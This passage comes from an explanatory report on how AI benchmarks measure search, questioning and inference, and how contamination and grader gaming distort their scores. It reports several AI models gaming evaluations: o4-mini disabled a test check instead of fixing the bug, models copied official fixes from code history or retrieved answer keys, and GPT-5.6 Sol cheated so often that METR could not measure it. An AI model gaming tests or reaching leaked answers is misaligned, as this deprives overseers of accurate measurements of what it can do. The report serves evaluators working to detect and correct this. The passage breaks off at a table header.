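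The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core set of tasks. 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on cell culture. There, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.059).

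Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI either lowering or raising the success rate. The results also suggested that people with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps of each task.

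The trial is good evidence against AI having a very large effect on novices, but only weak evidence about a moderate effect. Judging by the percentages, only four or five people in each group completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the true completion rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it. An easier main outcome would have produced more successes and a more precise estimate, but would have been less informative about the danger that prompted the trial.

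The result also depends on who participates and when the trial is run. Experts may benefit more than novices because they know what to ask, or less because they already know the answers. The trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. Even with the same models, people who have used AI every day for another year might do better. Trials like this take months to plan and run, so developers will often have replaced the models by the time the results are published.

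### BrowseComp's hard-to-find answers

To test whether a system can find information, evaluators need questions it can't answer from memory or with one obvious search. The best-known collection is BrowseComp, which Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 1,266 questions with short answers.

The question writers started with a fact as the answer and described it through details that each fit many candidates but together should fit only one. For example, a writer might start with a food fair and ask for "the fair, held in a port town in the 1990s, whose prize cheese came from a dairy that later burned down". Anyone given the fair's name can check it in a few minutes, but finding it could mean looking through hundreds of fairs.

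The writers also had to check that each question was hard. They confirmed that OpenAI's models of the time failed to answer it and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five simple searches. They aimed for questions that another person couldn't solve within ten minutes. When people later tried the questions without AI, they gave up on about 70% of them after two hours.

A writer who works backward from an answer to a question knows that the answer fits but can't be sure that no other does. For example, there might have been a second fair with an unlucky dairy, and a system that finds it will be marked wrong.

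In 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for long searches, scored 51.5%. The 2026 scores below come from R&D World's table and from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic lowered those two models' scores slightly after finding that they had reached some answers in unintended ways.

| Model | One agent (%) | Several agents (%) |
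|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | not listed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 87.9 | not listed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 |

On a test of 1,266 questions, chance alone can move a score near 88% by almost 2 points in either direction. The single-agent scores of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are therefore too close to tell apart, as are those of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

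The effort put into a search can matter as much as the model. Several agents can follow different leads at once, and they usually use more tokens in total than a single agent. Using several agents cut Mythos 5's failures from about 152 questions to 85. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 reports an 8-point gain from using several agents, which brings this smaller model close to the score of a single Opus 4.6 agent. A buyer who compared Sonnet's multi-agent score with Opus's single-agent score might conclude that the models search about equally well.

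Wei and colleagues found that Deep Research did better when it could use more computation. They also had it attempt each question 64 times. Combining the attempts improved accuracy by 15–25%, and the best method was usually to choose the answer to which the agent gave the highest confidence. So the agent had often found the right answer in one of its attempts and rated it above the others.

The strongest models now score close to the maximum on BrowseComp. Mythos 5, run with several agents, misses about 85 questions, and some of those may have faulty or ambiguous answers. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 reports results on newer tests that require more than one short answer, instead of a BrowseComp score.

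### Complete lists and long reports

Many of the questions in DeepSearchQA, a 900-question benchmark from Google DeepMind, require a complete list as the answer. A system has to collect items from many pages, notice when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when the list is complete.

Two measures show whether a system misses correct items or includes wrong ones. *Recall* is the share of all correct items that the system found, and *precision* is the share of the items it listed that are correct. Suppose ten of Marlow & Pike's suppliers raised their prices this year. If the assistant lists eight suppliers, of which six are correct, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Stopping the search early lowers recall, and adding guesses to the list lowers precision. A combined score can hide which of these happened, so evaluators should publish both recall and precision.

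Leading models score near the maximum on this test too. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives scores of 94.2% for Mythos 5 and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

Other questions can't be graded by matching the response to a set answer. DRACO, a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, has 100 research tasks based on real users' queries. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, covering accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and the quality of citations. An AI model then uses the scheme to mark the report written by the system being tested. When Anthropic ran the test, it had the system write its report to a file and graded only that file, so the system got no credit for facts it found but left out.

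Perplexity's researchers found that switching the AI marker could shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. The model they used as their main marker is no longer available, so Anthropic used another and warns that its scores are not comparable with the originals. DRACO is closer to real research than BrowseComp, but a score of 70%, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing which marker was used.

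### Asking useful questions

Some information isn't written down anywhere, and the system has to ask for it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this by removing one necessary fact from each reasoning problem and having models choose the question that would recover it. Models at the time did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They sometimes failed to identify the missing fact even in problems they could solve once given it. A model's success on complete problems is therefore weak evidence that it can tell when a fact is missing and which one it needs.

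When a task allows several questions, an evaluator can count how many the system needs. Suppose one of sixteen equally likely suppliers has overcharged Marlow & Pike, and a colleague knows which one but will answer only yes or no. The assistant can find the supplier in four questions if each question halves the remaining candidates, but it will need about 8.4 on average if it asks about one supplier at a time. The first question yields 1 bit of information if it halves the candidates, and about 0.34 bits on average if it asks about a single supplier. Both methods find the right supplier, so an evaluator who scored only the final answer would miss this difference.

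Tests that require an AI system to question colleagues often replace them with a script or another model. Real colleagues are harder to question because they may not know the answer or may lose patience after a few messages. The evaluator should also check that the replacement doesn't include unrequested facts in its replies that a person would have kept to herself.

A system can also learn by trying things out. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation but not its source code. It has to write a program that behaves the same way, without using the internet or tools that reconstruct the original code. It can run the original program to see how it handles unusual inputs. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests on Anthropic's version. The score depends on skill at both investigating and programming, so it doesn't measure how well the agent chose its inputs.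 ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring this because it also counts moves. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than a typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

### The price of a fact

Because more searching usually raises scores, a fair comparison of search ability has to include cost. The most direct measure is *cost per fact found*. It is like Irregular's cost per success, but counts only correct facts that the system found by searching.

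In the Marlow & Pike example, the assistant answered 20 of the 100 questions correctly with no sources and 50 with search. Suppose the run with search allowed 10 searches per question and cost $20, and the assistant answered 60 correctly in another run that allowed 40 searches per question and cost $80.

| Searches allowed per question | Correct answers | Added by search | Total cost | Cost per added fact | Cost of each further fact |
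|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 30 | $20 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | $80 | $2.00 | $6.00 |

The average cost in the larger run is $2.00, but the last ten facts cost $6.00 each. A firm that values a correct answer at $3 should therefore choose the smaller budget, even though the larger budget's average cost is below $3.

Developers more often publish cost per task. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) includes results from a legal benchmark in which models have to find the relevant facts across a set of source documents and apply them to a detailed brief. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many tasks as Claude Fable 5.2 at about one-sixth of the cost, so each passed task cost less than a twelfth as much. But a legal assignment involves finding facts, reasoning about them and writing, and the figure doesn't show which of these became cheaper.

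Time and the number of page requests can matter as well as money. A clerk with a customer on the phone cares about how long a search takes, and the owner of a small website cares about how many pages an agent requests. Reducing one of these measures can increase another. On ProgramBench, a team of five agents reached a score of 0.6 in half the time that one agent needed, but used more tokens. If an evaluator reports the number of searches, the time and the money spent, each reader can apply the limit that matters to them.

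### Judging sources and knowing when to stop

A high search score is weak evidence that a system can tell good sources from bad ones. BrowseComp's questions are designed to have answers that are easy to check, so a system that finds the right candidate can usually confirm it. Many practical questions don't have such answers. For example, if two websites give different delivery charges for the same supplier, the system has to decide which is current, and both pages may be undated.

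Testing an assistant's judgment about sources requires sources that disagree. The evaluator could put a correct contract and a plausible but superseded one in the folder, then see which the assistant follows and whether it mentions the conflict. Luo and Peng's false sentences are a harder version of this test, because nothing in their style showed they were false. A fair test of judgment should include a clue a careful reader could use, such as a later date or a signature.

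Access to the web can also make a system overconfident. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each BrowseComp answer and found that GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy less well when it could browse. Deep Research, the most accurate system they tested, was the worst calibrated. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but a BrowseComp accuracy score wouldn't show whether they are.

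Most search tests also don't reward a system for giving up. Every BrowseComp question has an answer, and a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so the best policy is to search until the budget runs out and then guess. At work, an assistant should stop when another search is unlikely to be worthwhile and admit that it hasn't found the answer. Higher accuracy can come with worse judgment about when to answer. Anthropic found that when the models answered factual questions without sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

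An evaluator can test whether an assistant stops when it should by including questions that no available source answers. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are unanswerable. A correct answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero. One assistant answers everything, gets 72 right and 28 wrong, and scores 44. A more cautious one gets 68 right and 6 wrong, declines the other 26, and scores 62. The first would have looked better if the evaluator had measured only accuracy on the 80 answerable questions, where it got 90% right and the second got 85%.

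## What does a score mean when the answer was within reach?

If a system can reach the answers to a test while taking it, a high score doesn't show whether it solved the problems or copied the answers. BrowseComp is meant to reward long searches through obscure pages, but a system that finds a copy of the answer key gets the same credit.

Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define solution contamination as a model's access to information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. It is easy to confuse with training contamination, which happens earlier, when a model learns a benchmark's questions and answers from its training data. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) call this internal leakage, and they use external leakage for answers that an agent retrieves during the test. Disconnecting a test from the web does not remove answers the model has already learned. CAISI also points out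 that a system can look up the answers to a benchmark published after its model's release.

*Grader gaming* means exploiting a flaw in automatic scoring to get credit without doing the task. OpenAI's o4-mini needed no leaked answer to pass one task on SWE-bench Verified. It disabled a check in the program instead of fixing the bug that triggered it.

Marlow & Pike's evaluator could face all three problems. The model might remember the company's accounts from training, or copy from the marking sheet in the folder. It might also list twenty figures in every reply, if the marking software accepts any reply that contains the correct figure.

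All of these problems can occur without any intention to cheat. According to CAISI's *Background*, a measurement loses its validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

### How answers get into a test

The most obvious leaks are published solutions. People who enter hacking competitions often post walkthroughs, and exam questions circulate on revision websites. Pages about the benchmark can also contain answers, for example when a paper quotes sample questions. Pang and colleagues found agents reading the solution records of earlier agents. Evaluators who publish transcripts so that others can check their work may therefore leak answers to the next system they test.

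Other leaks are inside the test environment, so cutting the internet connection doesn't prevent them. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file left in the environment.

Software repair tests can also leak answers. They use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, and a project's files usually include a history of every change. If the evaluator restores the code to the day of the bug but leaves the later history in place, the history still contains the fix. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix this way, identified that it was missing from the code it was working on, and reproduced it, including the explanatory comments.

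*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of this leak by running eight models on 300 repair tasks before and after removing the later history. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. A 6-point lead for Opus 4.7 over Qwen 3.6-flash before the removal could therefore have come entirely from the leak.

The effect also depends on whether the system looks where the answer is. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), researchers told two Qwen models to inspect the code history. The models scored about 17% and 21% higher when the later fixes were still in the files than on a cleaned version of the same benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro. An evaluator could therefore change a score substantially by adding a sentence of ordinary programming advice to the prompt.

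These leaks are common. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used could leak answers through either the code history or web search.

### What CAISI found in its logs

CAISI's own search found far fewer cases. Solution contamination produced a successful result in 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Both figures are lower bounds, because people confirmed every counted case but the automated search may have missed others. Grader gaming was more common on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where it produced successes in 4.8% of logs.

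The averages hide differences between models. On Cybench, CAISI found three successes of this kind by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by o3, and none by any other model. Both SWE-bench Verified cases were o3's, a rate of 0.4% over the 498 tasks it attempted. The average was lower because the four other models in that comparison had no such cases. Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at some later changes in the code history, but CAISI found no case in which it saw the official fix for its own task.

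Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, all 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench solution from clues in the question, and none guessed right.

These rates come from models from 2025 and earlier, in environments where finding the answer usually took some effort. They don't reliably predict what a 2026 model would do with the fix already in its working folder, as the 8-point loss for Opus 4.7 suggests.

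### How much does a leak raise the score?

The number of leaked answers is a poor measure of the damage, because the system might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. Let λ be the share of questions on which the system used a leak, p₁ its success rate on those questions with the leak, and p₀ its success rate on the same questions without it. The score is then too high by

λ × (p₁ − p₀).

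*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen et al., 2026) defines the *Mislead gap* as the difference in score on the same task with and without a shortcut. In the paper's paired comparisons, the gap ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 means that the shortcut earned the whole score. A gap that large has little effect on a benchmark's average if it affects one question in a thousand, but it can badly distort the average if it affects half of them.

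Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, estimated both parts for agents with web search. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam and two other question sets, and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the questions from Hugging Face. The agents had done so for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. One agent found a copy of a question on Hugging Face, compared the listed answer with its own calculation, and switched to the listed one.

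Questions with copies online might be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added roughly half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. That is a small difference, but it can be enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

Half a point is probably too low, because the check covered only one website and recognised copies by their addresses. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores on two of the three question sets were lower than with unrestricted search. The difference could come from pages that copy or discuss the benchmark, or from useful new pages unrelated to it. The date filter was also imperfect, because it relied on information that some pages lack.

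In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at what the retrieved pages contained. They distinguished three levels of leakage and recorded how often an agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, had the right answer immediately before and after each one. The table gives their results for MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Level | What the agent retrieves | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
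|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to the benchmark or a site that hosts it | 27.7 | 16.6 |
| Question context | The question's wording or the passage behind it, without the answer | 14.2 | 25.7 |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | 19.3 | 79.5 |

Wang and colleagues counted steps with no answer as wrong, so the low figures partly reflect agents that hadn't answered yet. Even so, only explicit answers consistently led to high accuracy. An evaluator who treated every visit to a benchmark's website as a copied answer would overestimate how often agents copy answers.

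Leakage was heaviest on older benchmarks. The agent retrieved explicit answers for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, compared with 3 of the 149 questions it attempted from Humanity's Last Exam. Yet Wang and colleagues report their largest inflation, up to 4%, on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no search result pointed to the benchmark (20.8%). But 3 leaked answers out of 149 can add at most 2 points. The rest of the difference must have another cause, perhaps that the two groups of questions weren't equally hard.

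A high rate of leakage can also have almost no effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The model could already answer nearly all the questions, so p₁ and p₀ were almost equal.

### When is finding an answer a skill?

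Pang and colleagues acknowledge that using an existing solution may be acceptable in everyday work even though it spoils a test. A programmer who finds that somebody has already fixed her bug saves a day's work, and her employer won't complain that she looked it up. This is why it may seem unfair to deny an AI system credit for doing the same thing on a test.

People use a score to predict how a system will do on new tasks. Sonnet 4.6 could copy the official fix only because the test had restored the code to an earlier version but left the later history in place. When a customer reports a new bug, there is no official fix to copy yet. Similarly, a benchmark's answer key exists only because someone wrote a test. When a system finds the fix or the answer key, the evaluator learns nothing from that about how the system would do without it.

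Other sources exist whether or not anyone runs a test, and when an agent uses these, what its score means depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leakage on the MedQA sample but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Finding an article that states the conclusion spoils the test if the claim is that the agent can reason about medical evidence, but not if the claim is that it can answer a doctor's questions using PubMed, since the doctor wants it to find such articles.

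One task in AutoLab, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues audited, asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts items in order. The task description mentioned a publicly documented best solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that solution and received full marks, with no sign in the transcript that it searched for a design itself. An engineer who needed a sorting network should use the published one, but the full marks are no evidence that the agent can discover good designs.

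A score is harder to interpret when an old bug returns. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that an earlier change to the code may already contain the fix. A maintainer would have that change too, and remembering how the team fixed the bug before is part of her job. The study's standard setup deletes the whole history, which prevents copying from later fixes but also removes this legitimate help. *Claw-SWE-Bench* deletes only what came after the bug, which is closer to a maintainer's situation but makes some repairs easier than they would be in a project with no such history.

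Whether a system broke a rule is a separate question from whether its score is valid. Shao and colleagues note that ordinary, permitted searching can invalidate a measurement. Systems also sometimes break a rule without affecting the score, for example by opening a forbidden file and not using it. An evaluator should therefore record rule-breaking and its effect on the score separately, since a buyer may care about the forbidden file even if the score is sound.

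A system that recognises a benchmark and finds its answer key has also shown an ability, perhaps a more worrying one than the skill under test. A security team would want to know about it. But it is a different ability, and counting it in a score for software repair or medical reasoning makes that score harder to interpret.

### A quarter of a point on BrowseComp

Anthropic's correction to Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score is an example of a leak with a small effect. After improving its method of detecting cheating, Anthropic found 11 problems that the multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. In two of them, the model identified the test and obtained the test's answers.

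Anthropic added the sources of the leaks to its blocklist and reran the 11 problems. The system solved 8 of them without the leaks, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the formula, λ was 11 out of 1,266, p₁ was 1 and p₀ was 8/11, which gives a drop of 0.24 points. Chance alone can move a BrowseComp score by several times that amount.

The smaller Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 affected problems, but Anthropic reports that it solved only 5 of them on the second attempt, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. With so few problems, the difference between 8 and 5 could easily be luck, but it could also mean that the weaker model depended more on the leaked answers.

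For the single-agent versions, Anthropic marked the affected solutions wrong (3 for Opus 4.6 and 9 for Sonnet 4.6) and didn't repeat them. This treats the single-agent versions more harshly and so slightly exaggerates the benefit of using several agents, though by much less than the 8 points Sonnet gained from them. Anthropic also marks leaked answers wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. Opus 4.6's score with tools on that test is 53.1% in some places and 53.0% in others because Anthropic later found three more cases.

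### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt most of the tasks so METR knows how long those tasks take. METR then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that relates success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

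GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
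| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon ranges from a long working day to nearly seven working weeks, depending on how its cheating is scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but it concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

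Both of METR's examples of the cheating involved access to information. In one task the model obtained details of the hidden tests, and in another it obtained source code that set out the expected answer. The second is clearly solution contamination. The first is closer to the boundary with grader gaming, since details of the tests can help a model satisfy the scorer without doing the work. METR doesn't break down the cheating by type in its post, so readers can't calculate from it how much of the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is due to leaked information.

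The effect is so much larger than on BrowseComp partly because the two measures weight tasks differently. BrowseComp gives each of its 1,266 questions equal weight, so 11 doubtful answers can't move the average by even one point. A time horizon for a strong model depends heavily on a small number of long tasks. If the model succeeds on those, its fitted success rate doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval around the 71-hour estimate.

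### How often do models try to cheat?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measured attempts in cybersecurity tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules and aims to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were:

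| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 |

The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance could move it by about 3 points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the test can't reliably rank the three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and suggests the details of each model's training matter more. It treats all the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

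These rates are far above CAISI's 0.3% and 0.1%, but CAISI counted only successful uses of leaked solutions, while AISI also counted failed attempts and behaviour that has little to do with finding answers, such as attacking a system that isn't the target. Searching the internet for solutions was one of the common kinds of behaviour AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it more than the other models.

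A 14% rate of attempted cheating therefore doesn't mean that 14% of a model's successes are false. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat. But this checking needs to be thorough. When a model attempts to cheat in one of every seven of 475 runs, missing a few successful cheats on the hardest tasks could change the conclusion.

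### What should evaluators do with affected runs?

An evaluator who finds a contaminated run can count it as a failure, leave it out, or block the source and run the task again. Each choice involves an assumption about p₀, the success rate the system would have had without the leak. Anthropic's counts for Opus 4.6 are detailed enough to calculate the BrowseComp score each choice would have produced.

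| Treatment of the 11 problems | Assumed success rate without the leak | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as successes | 100% | 86.81 |
| Count as failures | 0% | 85.94 |
| Leave out | Same as on the other problems | 86.69 |
| Block the source and rerun | Measured, 8 of 11 | 86.57 |

**Counting the run as a failure** takes little effort and ensures that no system gains from breaking the rules. It suits a claim about ordinary use, because a customer who has forbidden a method will not regard a result obtained with it as a success. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, applied this rule after reviewing all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard. It set eight scores to zero, six of them for looking up a known solution. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and no rank changed.

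When the claim is about the most a misuser could achieve, the same rule is dangerous because it can underestimate the system. A system that copied an answer, and so scored zero, might also have been able to work it out, as Opus 4.6 did on 8 of 11 problems. The rule is also unfair if the instructions never prohibited the source, because the system did only what the evaluator mistakenly allowed.

Leaving out affected runs can bias the score, because systems don't take shortcuts at random. If a system looks for leaked answers mostly when it is stuck, the discarded tasks will be harder than the rest and the remaining score will be too high. The distortion is usually small when violations are rare, which is when CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding runs. In a comparison, the evaluator should remove a leaked question for every model so that all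 of them are scored on the same questions.

**Blocking the source and rerunning** is usually the best remedy, because it measures how the system performs without the source instead of assuming it. Anthropic reran only the problems it had flagged, which costs little but leaves the effect of any undetected leaks in the score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* removed the later code history and reran every task, so its new scores also correct for runs where nobody had noticed the history being used. When a leak affects the whole environment, the full rerun is worth the money.

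Rerunning a test with the answers blocked is informative only to the extent that the block works. Han and colleagues found copies of benchmarks without the *canary string*, a marker that helps developers keep test questions out of training data. They also found unrestricted copies of datasets whose owners had limited access to the originals. They recommend several overlapping filters, since any one list of addresses will miss copies elsewhere. Pang and colleagues block known hosting sites and also filter out searches and results that contain a benchmark's name. Stricter filters also remove more legitimate material. Blocking all of GitHub, for instance, removes the published fixes but also the documentation for much of the software the system uses.

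Reporting several scores makes sense when a clean rerun is impossible or the treatments produce substantially different scores. On BrowseComp, the scores differ by less than a point, so a reader needs only the corrected score and a note of how Anthropic obtained it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was right to publish all three estimates, because anyone who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate could not have known how much it depended on the scoring rule.

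## What can a system infer from inputs that look harmless?

A system can infer facts that aren't in any of its inputs, so blocking a source doesn't always keep its contents from the system. Suppose Marlow & Pike uses an assistant to review orders and wants to hide which of the firm's two warehouses packed them, so it deletes the warehouse's name from every order. The assistant may still infer the warehouse from the mix of products, the delivery times and the way staff at each warehouse write their notes.

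### How weak clues add up

Suppose each warehouse packs half the orders, and each clue in an order points to the right warehouse 60% of the time. One clue is barely better than a coin toss. It multiplies the odds in favour of the warehouse it points to by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the clues are independent of each other among orders from the same warehouse, the factors multiply. When k clues point to one warehouse and m to the other, the odds in favour of the first are

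1.5^(k − m) to 1.

| Clues | Typical split, right to wrong | Odds in favour of the right warehouse | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 20 | 12 to 8 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 50 | 30 to 20 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

The clues for some orders split less favorably than this, but with 100 clues the assistant would still pick the right warehouse about 98% of the time. A clerk would reasonably dismiss any one of the clues, and she couldn't weigh a hundred of them at once.

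The calculation depends on the clues being independent. If all 100 exist only because one warehouse uses a different order form, together they provide no more evidence than the form itself. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the assistant had to pick one person out of 10,000, clues that multiplied the odds by 3,325 would leave it only about 25% sure.

### Hospitals, race and beer in X-rays

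Medical imaging researchers encountered this problem years before language models became common. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested image-recognition networks using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. One network learned to identify the source from the image alone, and was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

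Knowing which hospital an image came from helped greatly in diagnosing pneumonia, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed it, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH's. Zech and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

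A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on Indiana's. The network probably achieved much of its combined score by telling the two hospitals apart.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. Their three main collections contained about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients. When they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the collections and the racial group. Networks trained on chest CT scans and mammograms also did much better than chance.

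The researchers then tried to find the signal and mostly failed. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, made little difference. The networks still performed well when the images were filtered until the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays. In most cases, one-ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. This would be expected if many weak clues were spread across the image, but it doesn't prove that they were. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less neatly with the researchers' conclusion that disease wasn't the explanation.

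Later studies have found more of the explanation outside the organ that the scan is meant to show.

- **Heart MRI.** *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that networks could still predict race accurately after researchers removed the heart from the image. They relied most on areas such as the fat under the skin and flaws in the image.
- **Heart ultrasound.** In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well at different institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer well. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups.
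- **Chest X-rays.** *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, and cites work by Lotter on differences in how hospitals take the images.

*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs alone, so images aren't the only medical data that can reveal these traits.

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were trained on more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that the networks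 used differences between machines and clinical sites, so the knees themselves were almost certainly irrelevant. Diet varies by place, so signs of where an X-ray was taken are also weak evidence of what the patient eats.

### Places from photographs, people from text

Hill's networks had to learn their clues from labelled X-rays. General-purpose language models don't need this training because they have already learned many associations from text and pictures. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) were the first to systematically measure how well such models infer personal traits. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, income and location. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre used mainly in Melbourne.

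Researchers have since tested newer models on harder tasks. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent could name the person behind a forum profile. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) placed six models in Google Street View and asked where they were. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with 23 models and compared them with finalists in the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images.

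| Task | Best AI result | Human reference | Web search |
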